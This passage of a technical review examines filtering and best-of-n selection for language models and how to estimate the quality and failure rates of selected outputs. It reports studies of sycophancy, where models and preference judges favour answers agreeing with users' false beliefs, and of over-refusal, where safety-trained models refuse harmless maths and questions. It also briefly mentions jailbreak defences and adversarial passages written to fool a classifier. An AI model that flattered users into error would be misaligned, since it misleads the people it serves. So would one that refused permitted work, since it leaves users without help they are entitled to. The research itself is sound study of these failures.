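Other experiments found that safety and truthfulness improved together. *From Hallucinations to Jailbreaks* (2025) applied two defences against jailbreaks to LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about images. Its accuracy on a hallucination benchmark rose by 12.8 points with one defence and 10.6 with the other. *Addition by Subtraction* (Dashtbani and Dmitrienko, 2026) fine-tuned four models to make their refusals harder to disable and reports that the models also became more truthful. The evidence therefore supports the claim that some ways of making a model more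 truthful damage its refusals, but not that the two goals conflict in general. Developers should test for this damage.

### Truthful answers that tell the reader nothing

How truthful a model appears depends on how truthfulness is defined. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote the 817 questions in *TruthfulQA*, which span 38 categories, and counted an answer as truthful if it asserted nothing false. By that definition, a model that replied "No comment" to every question would be perfectly truthful. They therefore also scored whether each answer was informative, meaning that it reduced the uncertainty raised by the question, and reported how many answers were both truthful and informative.

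| | Truthful | Truthful and informative | False and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model, GPT-3 with a helpful prompt | 58% | 21% | 42% |
| Human participant | 94% | 87% | 6% |

In total, 63% of the model's answers were informative (the sum of the last two columns). If an error-free factuality filter had removed the false answers, only 36% of the rest would have been informative (21/58), while the human's share would have stayed at 93%. Filtering for truth therefore makes answers less informative only if the model often avoids error by saying little.

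GPT-3 is long out of date, and its results were unusually bad partly because Lin and colleagues had discarded many draft questions that it consistently answered correctly. Some of the benchmark's reference answers are also wrong or outdated, according to *HalluLens* (2025).

Newer benchmarks record whether a model answered correctly, answered wrongly or abstained. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, asked models 6,000 specialist questions and told them to answer only if confident. Their index is

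100 × (correct − incorrect) / (all questions)

A wrong answer loses as many points as a correct one gains, so guessing raises a model's expected score only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, GPT-5 answered 39% of the questions correctly but gave wrong answers to 81% of the rest. Claude 4.1 Opus answered only 36% correctly but had the highest index, 4.8, because it guessed less. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that always abstained would have scored zero and come fourth.

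The F-score used with SimpleQA, another set of factual questions, avoids that result. As *Towards Lightweight Reliability* (2026) gives it, for *c* correct, *i* incorrect and *a* abstained answers,

F = 2c / (2c + 2i + a)

A model that always abstains scores zero, but the formula also rewards guessing. Replacing an abstention with a guess that has probability *p* of being right adds 2*p* to the numerator, on average, and 1 to the denominator. This raises the score whenever *p* is above half the current F-score, so a model with an F-score of 0.4 gains from any guess that is more than 20% likely to be right.

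Models with the same score can abstain at very different rates, so some evaluations report abstention separately. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B both answered 38.8% of questions accurately, but Llama hallucinated on 30% and Gemma on 59%. Llama abstained on most of the rest. Other models abstained far more often, including GPT-5 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4, which each declined about half the questions. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic and English models, measures how often a model abstains when it fails to answer correctly. Two of the three leading models in its comparison almost never abstained in those cases.

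The same distinction matters in joint selection, because a factuality filter accepts an abstention as readily as it accepts a vague answer like E.

### When the judge prefers a mistake

Preference judgements can also work against factuality. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users even when they are wrong. If the judge rewards this agreement, best-of-n can return a false answer.

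Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested this with the preference model used to train Claude 2. They used it to choose the best of n responses, with n up to 32, from a version of Claude 1.3 trained only to be helpful. Choosing from more responses made the selected one less likely to adopt a user's suggested wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake, such as attributing a poem to the wrong poet. The improvement was larger when they also gave the preference model a request for truthfulness.

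Training with this preference model had a different effect: Claude 2 repeated users' mistakes more often as reinforcement learning went on. The comparison is loose because the starting models and prompts differed, but it is a reason not to assume that selection and training with the same judge will change truthfulness in the same direction.

A harder test used 266 misconceptions. For each one, the researchers drew 4,096 responses from a model instructed to agree with the user, and the preference model chose one. On the most difficult misconceptions, its choice was sycophantic about 75% of the time. A judge that always picked a truthful response when there was one would have made a sycophantic choice about 25% of the time. So for roughly half of these misconceptions, the model had produced a truthful response but the preference model ranked a sycophantic one above it. An accurate factuality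 filter applied before the ranking would have prevented these errors.

Such a filter may be hard to build, because people also struggle with persuasive errors. Crowdworkers without internet access usually preferred a response that explained why the user was wrong, but less reliably when the misconception was difficult. The preference model preferred the sycophantic response to a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction included an explanation, it preferred the sycophantic response 45% of the time for the most difficult misconceptions and less often for the rest.

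Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive a rule for when best-of-n makes an unwanted feature more common. Let g be 1 if an output agrees with the user's false belief and 0 otherwise, and let U be the share of the base distribution that scores no higher than that output. Then

change in the share of agreeing outputs = n × Cov(g, Uⁿ⁻¹)

The rule takes the covariance over the base distribution and assumes that ties in score are negligible. Suppose half of a model's answers agree with the user and have a mean U of 0.6, while the half that correct the user have a mean U of 0.4. With two draws, agreement rises by 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 10 points, from 50% to 60%. If only 5% of answers agreed and the gap in U were the same, agreement would rise by 1.9 points. A judge's bias therefore has the most effect when the model's answers are evenly split.

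Shapira and colleagues then measured how often reward models have this bias. For each question where the user suggested a wrong answer, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. Best-of-n selection made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the others. Selection can therefore reduce average sycophancy across all prompts while increasing it on about a third of them.

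They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward when a response agrees with a false belief. This requires a reliable detector of agreement. They did not test the correction, but they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-n.

Most sycophancy may not come from preference training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) used three benchmarks to test three small open models after each stage of training. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. After the previous stage, fine-tuning on example conversations, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training. One model, SmolLM3, agreed with users' stated opinions 71% of the time after pre-training. This rose to 92% after fine-tuning and stayed there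 after preference training.

These findings are consistent with the covariance rule, which allows for change in either direction. They suggest that agreement with the user will often already be common in the base distribution. An unbiased judge can reduce sycophancy, but if nearly every sampled output agrees with the user, the judge has few corrections to choose from.

### Refusing harmless questions

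Training for harmlessness can make a model refuse questions that are safe to answer, which researchers call over-refusal. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) describes two benchmarks for it, XSTest and OR-Bench, whose prompts sound risky but are harmless in context.

In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) show how severe the problem can become. They fine-tuned a version of Llama 3 that complied with most harmful requests, using harmful requests paired with refusals and about 22,000 ordinary instructions with answers. They then repeated the experiment with only 248 harmless examples, which they made by removing the harmful intent from the harmful requests.

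| | Before safety training | With ordinary instructions | With matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses school maths problems | 0% | 96% | 1% |
| Refuses general user questions | 5% | 57% | 21% |
| Refuses hard OR-Bench prompts | 17% | 99.9% | 59% |
| Complies with harmful requests (SORRY-Bench) | 86% | 1% | 8% |

The researchers attribute the refusals to harmless phrases in the harmful training examples. A request for help making a fake testimonial video, for example, includes "create a video" and "can you help me", and the model learns to refuse requests with those phrases as well. When the researchers removed the harmful intent from the training requests and kept the rest, one fine-tuned model refused 71% of the resulting harmless requests, compared with 4% before fine-tuning. Rewording these requests to be much less like the originals lowered the refusal rate to 45%.

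The matched examples helped a great deal, but the model still refused more harmless prompts than before on every benchmark. The refusal rates are approximate because they come from a search for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", which can miss a partial refusal.

Whether over-refusal counts as a loss of truthfulness depends on how truthfulness is defined. Mahmoud and colleagues define it to include not withholding harmless information unnecessarily, so some refusals conflict with truthfulness by definition. If factuality means only that an output states nothing false, over-refusal reduces informativeness but not factuality. For example, a refusal to solve a maths problem contains no false statement, so it would score well on a measure of truth alone.

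### The answer depends on the prompt

None of this evidence gives a joint acceptance rate. Mahmoud and colleagues measured truth and harm on different prompts, TruthfulQA pairs truth with informativeness rather than harm, and the sycophancy experiments did not measure harm. No study seems to have labelled the same outputs for both properties on any kind of prompt, so conclusions about selection have to rest partly on reasoning.

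Factuality and harmlessness probably go together in medical and other practical advice, because false advice is often dangerous. In tests by Lin and colleagues, GPT-3 produced the claim that coughing can help stop a heart attack, which is false and could delay treatment. A factuality filter would prevent that harm, although it would still accept an answer like B, which is true but omits a warning.

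Factuality and harmlessness also align when a user asks for disinformation. In one of Mahmoud and colleagues' examples, a model steered towards truth with TruthX explained how to write an article claiming, without evidence, that a vaccine has deadly side effects. The finished article would be both false and harmful, but a factuality filter might accept the instructions for writing it, because they need not contain a false statement. The harm filter is therefore still necessary.

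Factuality and harmlessness conflict most clearly when someone asks for dangerous information, such as instructions for making a weapon. Among the outputs that comply, the accurate ones are the most harmful. Suppose 80% of a model's outputs are refusals, 10% are working instructions and 10% are instructions with errors that would make them fail. A factuality filter removes the faulty instructions, which raises the share of working instructions among the remaining outputs from 10% to about 11%. Adding a harm filter leaves only refusals, which is the right result for this kind of prompt.

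A correct answer to a harmless question that sounds dangerous is both factual and harmless. The conflict comes from a classifier or model that reacts to the wording. Refusals pass both filters, so the joint acceptance rate would not reveal the problem, and developers have to count refusals separately.

When a prompt contains a user's mistaken belief, the main risk is that the preference judge will favour answers that agree with it. Filtering for factuality before ranking should help if the classifier can recognise well-written errors. If acting on the belief would be dangerous, the harm filter can also reject answers that agree with it.

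## How is the quality of the selected outputs estimated from samples?

The direct way to measure a selection system is to run it and the unfiltered model on the same prompts and ask people which outputs they prefer. The result holds for only one threshold, so comparing twenty thresholds takes twenty rounds of human judgements. A cheaper method is to have people judge a set of outputs from the unfiltered model once, then calculate how each possible selection system would have done.

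Estimating the quality of selected outputs from samples is a form of off-policy evaluation, which means assessing one system using data from another. *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback* (2024) covers the general problem of using human rankings of one model's responses to assess a different model without a new human study. Filters and best-of-n are easier cases because they return only outputs sampled from the base model.

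### An experiment on stories without injuries

In 2022, Ziegler and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked this way when they built their filter against injuries to story characters. The system reads three sentences of a story and adds one more, generated by GPT-Neo, a 2.7-billion-parameter language model they had fine-tuned on fan fiction. They chose injuries because people without special training can recognise them and small models can handle the task.

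The classifier is a separate model with 304 million parameters. To make it cautious, the researchers trained it to treat every passage that a labeller had marked "unsure" as describing an injury. They compared four versions, the first trained only on ordinary passages. For the others, they replaced some of these, in turn, with passages that people had written to fool the classifier, machine paraphrases of those passages, and rewrites that people made using a tool that suggested misleading word changes.

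The researchers wanted the lowest threshold that did little damage to story quality, which they measured by how often the filtered stories were preferred to the unfiltered generator's.

### Judging each pair once

For each prompt, Ziegler and colleagues drew several pairs of completions from the generator without using the classifier to filter them. Contractors compared the two completions in each pair and gave the better one 1 point and the other 0, or 0.5 to each if they saw no difference.

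The researchers could then choose any threshold and calculate a score for each prompt:

(points won by the completions that pass) / (number of completions that pass)

The estimated preference rate is the average of these scores over all prompts. If no completion passes for a prompt, that prompt scores 0, as if the filtered system had lost the comparison. Ziegler and colleagues also tried using a row of dots as the system's fallback and estimating the quality of that, with broadly similar results.

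The method works because a completion that passes the filter is a random draw from the filtered distribution, while its partner is a draw from the base distribution. The contractor who compared the two completions has in effect compared the filtered system with the base system, even though nobody had chosen a filter yet.

Suppose the ibuprofen prompt gives the four pairs A–C, E–B, E–A and C–D. The judge prefers A, B, A and C. The same four judgements give an estimate for each filter:

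| Filter | Outputs that pass | Points | Estimated preference rate | True preference rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality only | A, E, B, E, A | 3 of 5 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Harm only | A, E, E, A, D | 2 of 5 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Both | A, E, E, A | 2 of 4 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

Four pairs are too few for an accurate estimate, but we can calculate the true rates from the table of probabilities, counting a tie as half a win. Against a random answer from the base model, A wins 80% of the time and ties 20%, so its rate is 0.9. E never wins and ties 30% of the time, so its rate is 0.15. With both filters, the system returns A 40% of the time and E 60%, so its preference rate is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.45.

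The factuality filter lowers mean quality but still has a preference rate slightly above 50%, because the preference rate doesn't measure the size of each win or loss. The filter makes A, B and E more common. A and B often win, but E loses by a wide margin.

When both completions in a pair pass, they share one point between them whatever the contractor decides. Only a pair with one passing and one rejected completion can move the estimate away from 50%. If Z is the acceptance rate and *w* is how often a passing output beats a rejected one, with ties counted as half, then for a single prompt

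preference rate = 1/2 + (1 − Z)(*w* − 1/2)

In the ibuprofen example, *w* is 0.4, because A beats every rejected answer and E beats none. With Z = 0.5, this gives 0.45 again. A filter that rejects a tenth of the outputs can lower the preference rate by at most 5 points, even if every rejected output is better than every accepted one.

Scores have to be averaged within each prompt and then across prompts, because the finished system answers each prompt once. Suppose eight completions pass for an easy prompt and earn half the available points, while only one passes for a hard prompt and earns none. Pooling all nine would give a win rate of 44%, but the estimate for a system that answers both prompts equally often is 25%, the average of 50% and 0%.

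This averaging also introduces a small error when there are few pairs. If only one or two completions pass, they are mostly paired with rejected ones, and those comparisons count for too much. With four pairs from the ibuprofen prompt, the estimate averages 0.441 instead of 0.45. About a fifth of that difference comes from the rule that an empty prompt scores 0. The error shrinks as the number of pairs grows, and the part caused by the overweighted comparisons disappears if raters like passing and rejected outputs equally.

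### How many pairs does a prompt need?

A strict filter may reject nearly every completion of a violent scene, so a fixed number of pairs would waste judgements on easy prompts and leave hard ones without a passing completion. Ziegler and colleagues therefore estimated the share *r* of completions that would pass a very strict threshold, 0.0007, by sampling until ten had passed. They then set the number of pairs to

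M = ln(0.1) / ln(1 − *r*)

with a minimum of 4 and a maximum of 100. If half the completions pass, the formula gives 3.3 and the minimum applies. If 10% pass, it gives 22 pairs, and below about 2.3% the maximum applies.

The researchers intended a 90% chance that at least one completion would pass. The formula gives that chance for M completions, but M pairs contain 2M completions, so the chance is about 99% wherever neither limit applies. Their final thresholds were also more lenient than 0.0007, so fewer prompts had no passing completion.

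The penalty for hard prompts doesn't quite match the finished system. If 1% of completions for a prompt pass, a pool of 100 pairs (200 completions) contains no passing completion 13% of the time. The finished system stops after 100 single draws, so it would return nothing for that prompt 37% of the time.

### The results

For each classifier, Ziegler and colleagues chose the lowest threshold at which the 95% confidence interval for the preference rate stayed above 48%. This search favours thresholds whose estimates happen to be too high, so they checked the result on 5,000 new prompts, comparing one output from the filtered system with one from the unfiltered generator.

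| Examples used to train the classifier | Threshold | Preference rate | Harmless outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary passages | 0.0017 | 49.3% ± 0.7 | 25.5% |
| Adding handwritten attacks | 0.0021 | 49.6% ± 0.7 | 27.0% |
| Adding paraphrases | 0.0017 | 49.2% ± 0.7 | 27.8% |
| Adding tool-assisted rewrites | 0.0018 | 49.4% ± 0.7 | 24.5% |

All four systems stayed above the 48% limit in the new comparison, so the offline estimates were good enough for their purpose. The researchers conclude that filtering did not significantly reduce quality. A small loss is still more likely than none, since all four rates are below 50% and one interval has an upper bound of 49.9%.

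The rates stayed close to 50% partly because about three quarters of random outputs passed. With a quarter rejected, a rate 0.6 points below 50% means passing outputs beat rejected ones about 47.6% of the time. The true figure may be closer to 50%, because the check also counted a loss whenever the system found no acceptable completion in 100 tries.

Many of the comparisons were probably ties. If each of the 5,000 prompts had produced a clear winner, the interval would have been about ± 1.4 points, twice as wide as the reported ± 0.7. Assuming one judgement per prompt, the narrower interval suggests that raters saw no difference in roughly three quarters of the pairs. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the filter did not make single sentences noticeably worse, but a more discerning judge might have found a larger difference.

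By the researchers' estimate, between two and five in 100,000 of the filtered outputs still contained an injury.

### Two rejection rates for one filter

At these thresholds, the classifiers rejected about 25% of random outputs but 50 to 60% of the completions that the system proposed while resampling. The second rate is probably higher because most of the rejected proposals come from a few difficult prompts. A calm scene needs one or two draws, while a fight may need dozens.

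Suppose 95% of prompts have an acceptance rate of 0.78 and 5% have a rate of 0.05. If the system draws one random completion per prompt, it rejects 26% of them. With resampling, an ordinary prompt takes 1.3 draws on average and a difficult one takes 20, for an overall average of 2.2. The system accepts one of those 2.2 draws, so it rejects 55% of all draws. Ziegler and colleagues' estimates of the draws needed per prompt, which ranged from 1 to 100, fit this account.

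The lower figure shows how often a filter with a single draft would refuse. The higher one determines how much compute resampling needs. Testing the filter on one output per prompt would have given an estimate of 1.3 draws per answer, but the system needs between 2 and 2.5.

### Would the result hold for other tasks?

Ziegler and colleagues attribute much of their filter's reliability to the strict thresholds that this task allowed, but leave open whether other kinds of writing would allow them too. Strict thresholds were possible here because injuries were rare in the ordinary passages and a story can usually continue just as well without harming anyone. In the ibuprofen example, half of the answers fail, and most of those that pass are vague.

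Some story prompts had the same difficulty. For a few of them, including one in which sharp-toothed creatures turn on a group of soldiers, the system found no completion that the classifier accepted.

Raters judged one added sentence at a time, so their comparisons would not reveal a loss of quality that appears only over a longer output. For example, a filter that turned a story away from danger at every sentence might make the whole story dull.

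### Estimating best-of-n from one set of samples

A filter accepts or rejects each output on its own, whereas best-of-n returns an output only if it scores highest among the n drawn. An estimate for best-of-n must therefore account for the sets of n samples in which each output would score highest.

The obvious method is to draw *n* outputs, pick the winner, record its quality, and repeat. *WebGPT* (2021), a paper on a question-answering model that searches the web, calls this very wasteful because every repetition needs *n* new outputs, which can't be reused for other values of *n*. It instead draws one pool of *N* outputs, with *N* at least as large as *n*, and considers every possible set of *n* from that pool.

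Nobody has to list the sets. Sort the pool from the lowest selection score to the highest, so that the output of rank *i* has *i* − 1 outputs below it. That output wins a set if the set contains it and the other *n* − 1 members all come from the *i* − 1 below. There are C(*i* − 1, *n* − 1) such sets, where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. Dividing by the total number of sets gives the weight of each rank:

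estimate = Σ [C(*i* − 1, *n* − 1) / C(N, *n*)] × *q*ᵢ

Here *q*ᵢ is the quality of the output of rank *i*, and the sum runs from *i* = *n* to N. For a pool of five outputs and *n* = 2, the weights from worst to best are 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The estimator is unbiased, meaning it is correct on average, because each set of *n* outputs has the same distribution as *n* independent draws.

Outputs with the same score should share their weights equally. This matters for short answers, which a model often repeats word for word. For a group of identical outputs, let L be the number in the pool that score lower and E the number that score no higher. The group's total weight is (C(E, *n*) − C(L, *n*)) / C(N, *n*). This is the finite-pool counterpart of the exact best-of-n probability, F(*y*)ⁿ − F⁻(*y*)ⁿ.

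Reusing outputs across sets saves work and makes the estimate more precise. Suppose a developer has 40 answers to the ibuprofen question and wants to estimate how often best-of-four returns A, where the true rate is 59%. Splitting the answers into ten separate sets of four gives a standard error of 16 percentage points. Using all 91,390 possible sets of four reduces it to 13 points, which would take 56 answers with separate sets. The developer can also use the same 40 answers to estimate the best-of-*n* rate for any other *n* up to 40.

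For large *n*, though, the estimate depends on very few outputs. The top-ranked output has a weight of *n*/N, so an estimate for best-of-32 from a pool of 64 gives half the weight to one answer. The pool also can't be smaller than *n*, which Walder and Karkhanis (2025) prove in *Pass@K Policy Optimization* for outputs that are simply right or wrong. For such outputs, the estimator reduces to a standard measure for code-writing models called pass@k, which is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If *c* of the N attempts succeed, the estimate is 1 − C(N − *c*, *k*) / C(N, *k*).

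The formula has lasted. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses it to evaluate models from a fixed set of attempts.

The score that sorts the pool and the quality that enters the sum should come from different sources. *WebGPT* sorts answers with one reward model and estimates their quality with a second, trained on separate data, because the first will tend to overrate whatever it selects. These estimates predicted human preferences well for *n* up to 64. According to the paper, they would probably become too high for large enough *n*, when the second model's errors also matter. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) does the same, with a "gold" reward model standing in for true quality.

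### Adding a filter to the best-of-n estimate

None of these papers gives a version for a system that filters its candidates before ranking them. The extension below is an original derivation, and its only change to the counting is to rank all rejected outputs below all those that pass. An output that passes is then selected from exactly the sets in which it is the best acceptable candidate. A set containing only rejected outputs gets the value of the fallback, *f*.

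If R of the N outputs fail the filter, C(R, *n*) sets contain nothing acceptable, and the estimate is

[C(R, *n*) / C(N, *n*)] × *f* + Σ [C(*i* − 1, *n* − 1) / C(N, *n*)] × *q*ᵢ

where the sum now runs over the ranks of the passing outputs, from R + 1 to N. The result is unbiased for the same reason as before, provided that the developer fixed the filter before seeing the pool.

Take five outputs and *n* = 2. Two outputs fail, the other three have qualities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and the fallback is worth 0.1. The five outputs form ten pairs:

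| What the system returns | Number of pairs | Value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback (both outputs rejected) | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Output of quality 0.2 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Output of quality 0.3 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| Output of quality 0.4 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| Total | 10 | | **0.30** |

The same five outputs also give estimates for other orders of filtering and ranking. If the system keeps drawing until two outputs pass and returns the better one, only the three passing outputs count. They form three pairs, and the estimate is (0.3 + 0.4 + 0.4)/3, or about 0.37. If the system picks the better of two outputs first and then filters it, the estimate also depends on how the judge ranks the rejected outputs. If it ranks both above the other three, the seven of the ten pairs that contain a rejected output end in the fallback, and the estimate drops to 0.18.

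The developer has to justify the value chosen for the fallback, *f*. Setting it to zero, as in the main analysis of the story experiment, treats returning no output as the worst possible result, while a higher *f* makes strict filters look better. In the example, raising *f* from 0.1 to 0.3 adds only 0.02 to the estimate, because one pair in ten uses the fallback. If the filter rejected four of five outputs, six pairs in ten would use it, and the choice of *f* would largely determine the result.

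### When only one output per prompt has a known quality

The estimators for best-of-n need a quality value for every output that might be selected, but a company that has deployed a model often has much less data. For each prompt, it may have recorded only one response and one sign of how good it was, such as whether the user was satisfied. The company can sample more responses from the model, but it doesn't know how users would have reacted to them.

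Standard off-policy evaluation methods reweight the recorded responses. If the new system would return a response three times as often as the old one did, that response counts three times. Computing the weight requires the probability of the whole response under both systems, but companies that provide models over the internet often return only the text.

Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, show that best-of-n doesn't need those probabilities. Dividing the probability that best-of-n returns *y* by the probability that one draw does gives

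weight(*y*) = (F(*y*)ⁿ − F⁻(*y*)ⁿ) / (F(*y*) − F⁻(*y*))

which depends only on how *y* ranks among the model's outputs. A developer can estimate that rank by drawing more responses and counting how many score lower. With *n* = 2 and no ties, the estimated weight is simply twice the share that score lower. If 30 of 40 extra responses score below the recorded one, its weight is 1.5.

The second ingredient is a model that predicts the quality of any response. Schweisthal and colleagues apply the subset estimator to its predictions, which gives a first guess at the value of best-of-n, and then correct the guess with the recorded qualities:

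value = predicted quality of the best-of-n winner + weight × (recorded quality − predicted quality of the recorded response)

The final estimate is the average of this quantity over all the recorded prompts. Statisticians call this kind of estimator doubly robust because it is right on average if either the predictions or the weights are right. The rank-based weights are right on average by construction, so the estimate is too, even if the predictions are poor.

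The ibuprofen example shows why. The true average quality under best-of-four is 0.84. Suppose a useless predictor gives every answer a quality of 0.5, so the first guess is also 0.5. When the recorded answer is A, whose weight is 2.95, the correction is 2.95 × (0.9 − 0.5), or 1.18. When it is E, whose weight is 0.03, the correction is close to zero. The corrections average 0.34 over what the base model writes, which brings the estimate to 0.84. A perfect predictor would have made every correction zero and the estimate much less noisy.

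The researchers first tested the method on artificial data with 4,096 recorded responses and a deliberately flawed predictor. They compared the method with using predictions alone and using weighted records alone, and counted how often each one's 95% confidence interval contained the true value.

| Method | Average error, n = 8 | Intervals containing the truth | Average error, n = 256 | Intervals containing the truth |
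|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 0.049 | 0% | 0.369 | 0% |
| Weighted records only | 0.002 | 94.0% | 0.002 | 88.7% |
| Doubly robust | 0.001 | 94.7% | 0.003 | 94.0% |

The predictions were badly wrong for *n* = 256 because the flaw affected rare responses, which best-of-256 selects often. The doubly robust intervals there were somewhat wider than those from weighted records alone (0.46 versus 0.38), so a bad predictor can make the estimate less precise, though it doesn't bias it.

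A second test used GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, with three small language models and two reward models. The researchers stored 512 answers to each problem and revealed the correctness of one. For *n* = 256, the intervals from weighted records alone were 1.7 to 5.5 times as wide as the doubly robust ones. Estimates from predictions alone remained biased even with a reward model that ranked the answers accurately, because a model can rank answers correctly and still be wrong about how many are correct.

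The estimates quickly become less precise as *n* grows, a limitation that Schweisthal and colleagues acknowledge. Best-of-256 mostly returns responses from the top 1% of the model's output, and few of the recorded responses are that good. By a standard approximation for long answers without ties, 4,096 weighted responses are as informative as 960 unweighted ones when *n* is 8, and 32 when *n* is 256.

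Choosing the *n* with the highest estimate is therefore risky, because the noisiest estimates are the most likely to be highest by chance. Schweisthal and colleagues suggest calculating a lower confidence limit for the improvement over a single draw, adjusted for the number of values of *n* compared. The developer then picks the *n* with the highest limit, or uses a single draw if no limit is above zero. In the maths test, where a high reward score could come with lower accuracy, this rule led to harmful choices less often than taking the highest estimate.

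### When the judge's scores select and evaluate

Many developers have no human judgements and use a language model as the judge. The judge may score the same output differently on different runs, and selection favours outputs whose scores happened to be too high. If developers then report the selected outputs' scores as the system's quality, they overstate it.

Suppose two answers both have a true quality of 0.5, and the judge scores each one independently, either 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low with equal probability. The higher of the two scores is 0.6 three quarters of the time and 0.4 otherwise, so it averages 0.55. Selecting the higher-scoring answer therefore appears to add 0.05, although the answers are equally good. The apparent gain grows with more candidates.

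Shah and Li (2026), in *Holdout Best-of-N*, work out when a developer can avoid this error without collecting more scores. They assume that the judge has scored each candidate K times and that the errors are independent. Their method uses some of the scores to select the winner and the rest to evaluate it. With three scores per candidate, it selects a winner using the first two and evaluates that winner using the third. It then repeats this twice, holding out the first score and then the second for evaluation. The average of the three results is unbiased because no score is used to evaluate a winner it helped to select. The method uses the same rank weights as *WebGPT* to cover every possible set of candidates.

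The estimate applies to a system that selects on two scores, not three. Shah and Li prove that this limit is unavoidable. With K scores per candidate, an unbiased estimate exists for a system that selects on J scores if and only if J is less than K. Their proof uses scores of 0 or 1. The average of anything calculated from K such scores is a polynomial of degree at most K in the candidate's true mean, while the value of selecting on J scores is a polynomial of degree J + 1.

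A developer with one judge score per candidate therefore has no generally valid way to estimate the quality of best-of-n from those scores. The developer can remove the bias with just one more judge call, by scoring the winner again and using only the new score.

In a simulation of best-of-eight with true qualities between 0.2 and 0.8 and a very noisy judge, using the same score to select the winner and estimate its quality gave a typical error of about 0.84, which is larger than the whole range of true qualities. Rotating through four scores per candidate reduced the error to 0.24, but takes 32 scores for each set of eight candidates. Selecting on one score and rescoring only the winner three times takes 11, and gave a more precise average over many sets for the same total number of scores.

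Holding back some of the judge's scores from selection and using them to estimate the selected output's quality gives an unbiased estimate, but not always the most accurate one. When the judge has scored each candidate many times, averaging all the scores removes most of the noise, so using the same averages for both selection and estimation does little harm. Shah and Li compared the two approaches in nine simulated cases with 16 scores per candidate, and reusing the scores gave the smaller mean squared error in seven. Holding scores back matters most when there are few scores and many similar candidates.

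Developers should also base confidence intervals on the number of prompts. Shah and Li point out that the candidates, scores and rotations for one prompt are not independent observations. Even thousands of overlapping sets from ten prompts provide little information about results on a new prompt.

The most doubtful assumption is that the judge's errors are independent. A judge that overrates long answers will probably do so every time, so a second score from it will repeat the mistake. In another simulation by Shah and Li, the supposedly unbiased estimate was 0.04 too high on a quality scale from 0 to 1 when the repeated errors had a correlation of 0.1, and 0.24 too high when the correlation was 0.8. They tested only simulated scores, so how far real judges depart from the assumption is unknown. Human comparisons of the returned outputs, like those on the 5,000 story prompts, avoid the problem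 because the raters do not share the classifier's errors.

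## How many bad outputs still pass, and can their rate be guaranteed?

A filter's false negative rate is the share of bad outputs that it accepts. Its failure rate is the share of accepted outputs that are bad, which is the rate users notice.

Bayes' rule connects them. If a share *b* of the base distribution is bad, and the filter has a false negative rate *m* and a false positive rate *f*, then

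failure rate = *b m* / (*b m* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *f*))

Suppose a harm filter accepts 5% of harmful answers and rejects 10% of harmless ones. On the ibuprofen question, where 40% of the model's answers are harmful, the failure rate (the share of accepted answers that are harmful) is 0.02/0.56, or 3.6%. On a question where only 2.4% of answers are harmful, the same filter has a failure rate of 0.14%. A developer therefore needs to know how often the model produces harmful answers, as well as the filter's false negative rate, to estimate how many of the answers users receive are harmful.

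### Counting each prompt once

If a developer draws one output per prompt and labels only those that pass, hard prompts are underrepresented in the labeled sample, as they are in a training set built by discarding failures. The share of bad outputs in that sample correctly estimates the rate for a system that refuses when its only draft fails, but not for one that resamples until an output passes.

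For example, suppose two prompts have acceptance rates of 0.9 and 0.1. None of the accepted outputs are bad for the first prompt, and 10% are bad for the second. With 1,000 drafts per prompt, 900 pass for the first and 100 for the second. Ten of the accepted outputs are bad, so the pooled failure rate is 1%. But the resampling system answers both prompts equally often, so its failure rate is the average of 0% and 10%, which is 5%.

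In the story experiment, Ziegler and colleagues corrected for this by weighting each accepted output by 1/*a*, where *a* is the acceptance rate of its prompt. A prompt contributes an accepted output to the sample with probability *a*, so after weighting, every prompt counts once on average:

failure rate = (sum of 1/*a* over accepted outputs that are bad) / (sum of 1/*a* over all accepted outputs)

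In the example, each of the 100 outputs from the harder prompt counts as 10. The bad ones then have a total weight of 100 out of 2,000, or 5% again.

The researchers estimated each acceptance rate from 100 further completions of the prompt. The formula printed in their paper sums over the whole test set. That would include the injuries the classifier caught and would probably give a rate above 2%. Their results make sense only if both sums cover accepted outputs alone.

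| Examples used to train the classifier | Injuries accepted | Failures per 100,000 (95% interval) | Failures per 100,000 if pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary passages | 2 of 2,447 | 3.0 (0 to 7.0) | 2.8 |
| Adding handwritten attacks | 3 of 2,447 | 4.9 (0 to 10.0) | 4.2 |
| Adding paraphrases | 2 of 2,447 | 3.4 (0 to 8.0) | 2.8 |
| Adding tool-assisted rewrites | 2 of 2,447 | 2.2 (0 to 5.6) | 2.7 |

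The last column is calculated from the published false positive rates. Weighting made little difference here only because the few injuries that passed came from prompts with fairly high acceptance rates.

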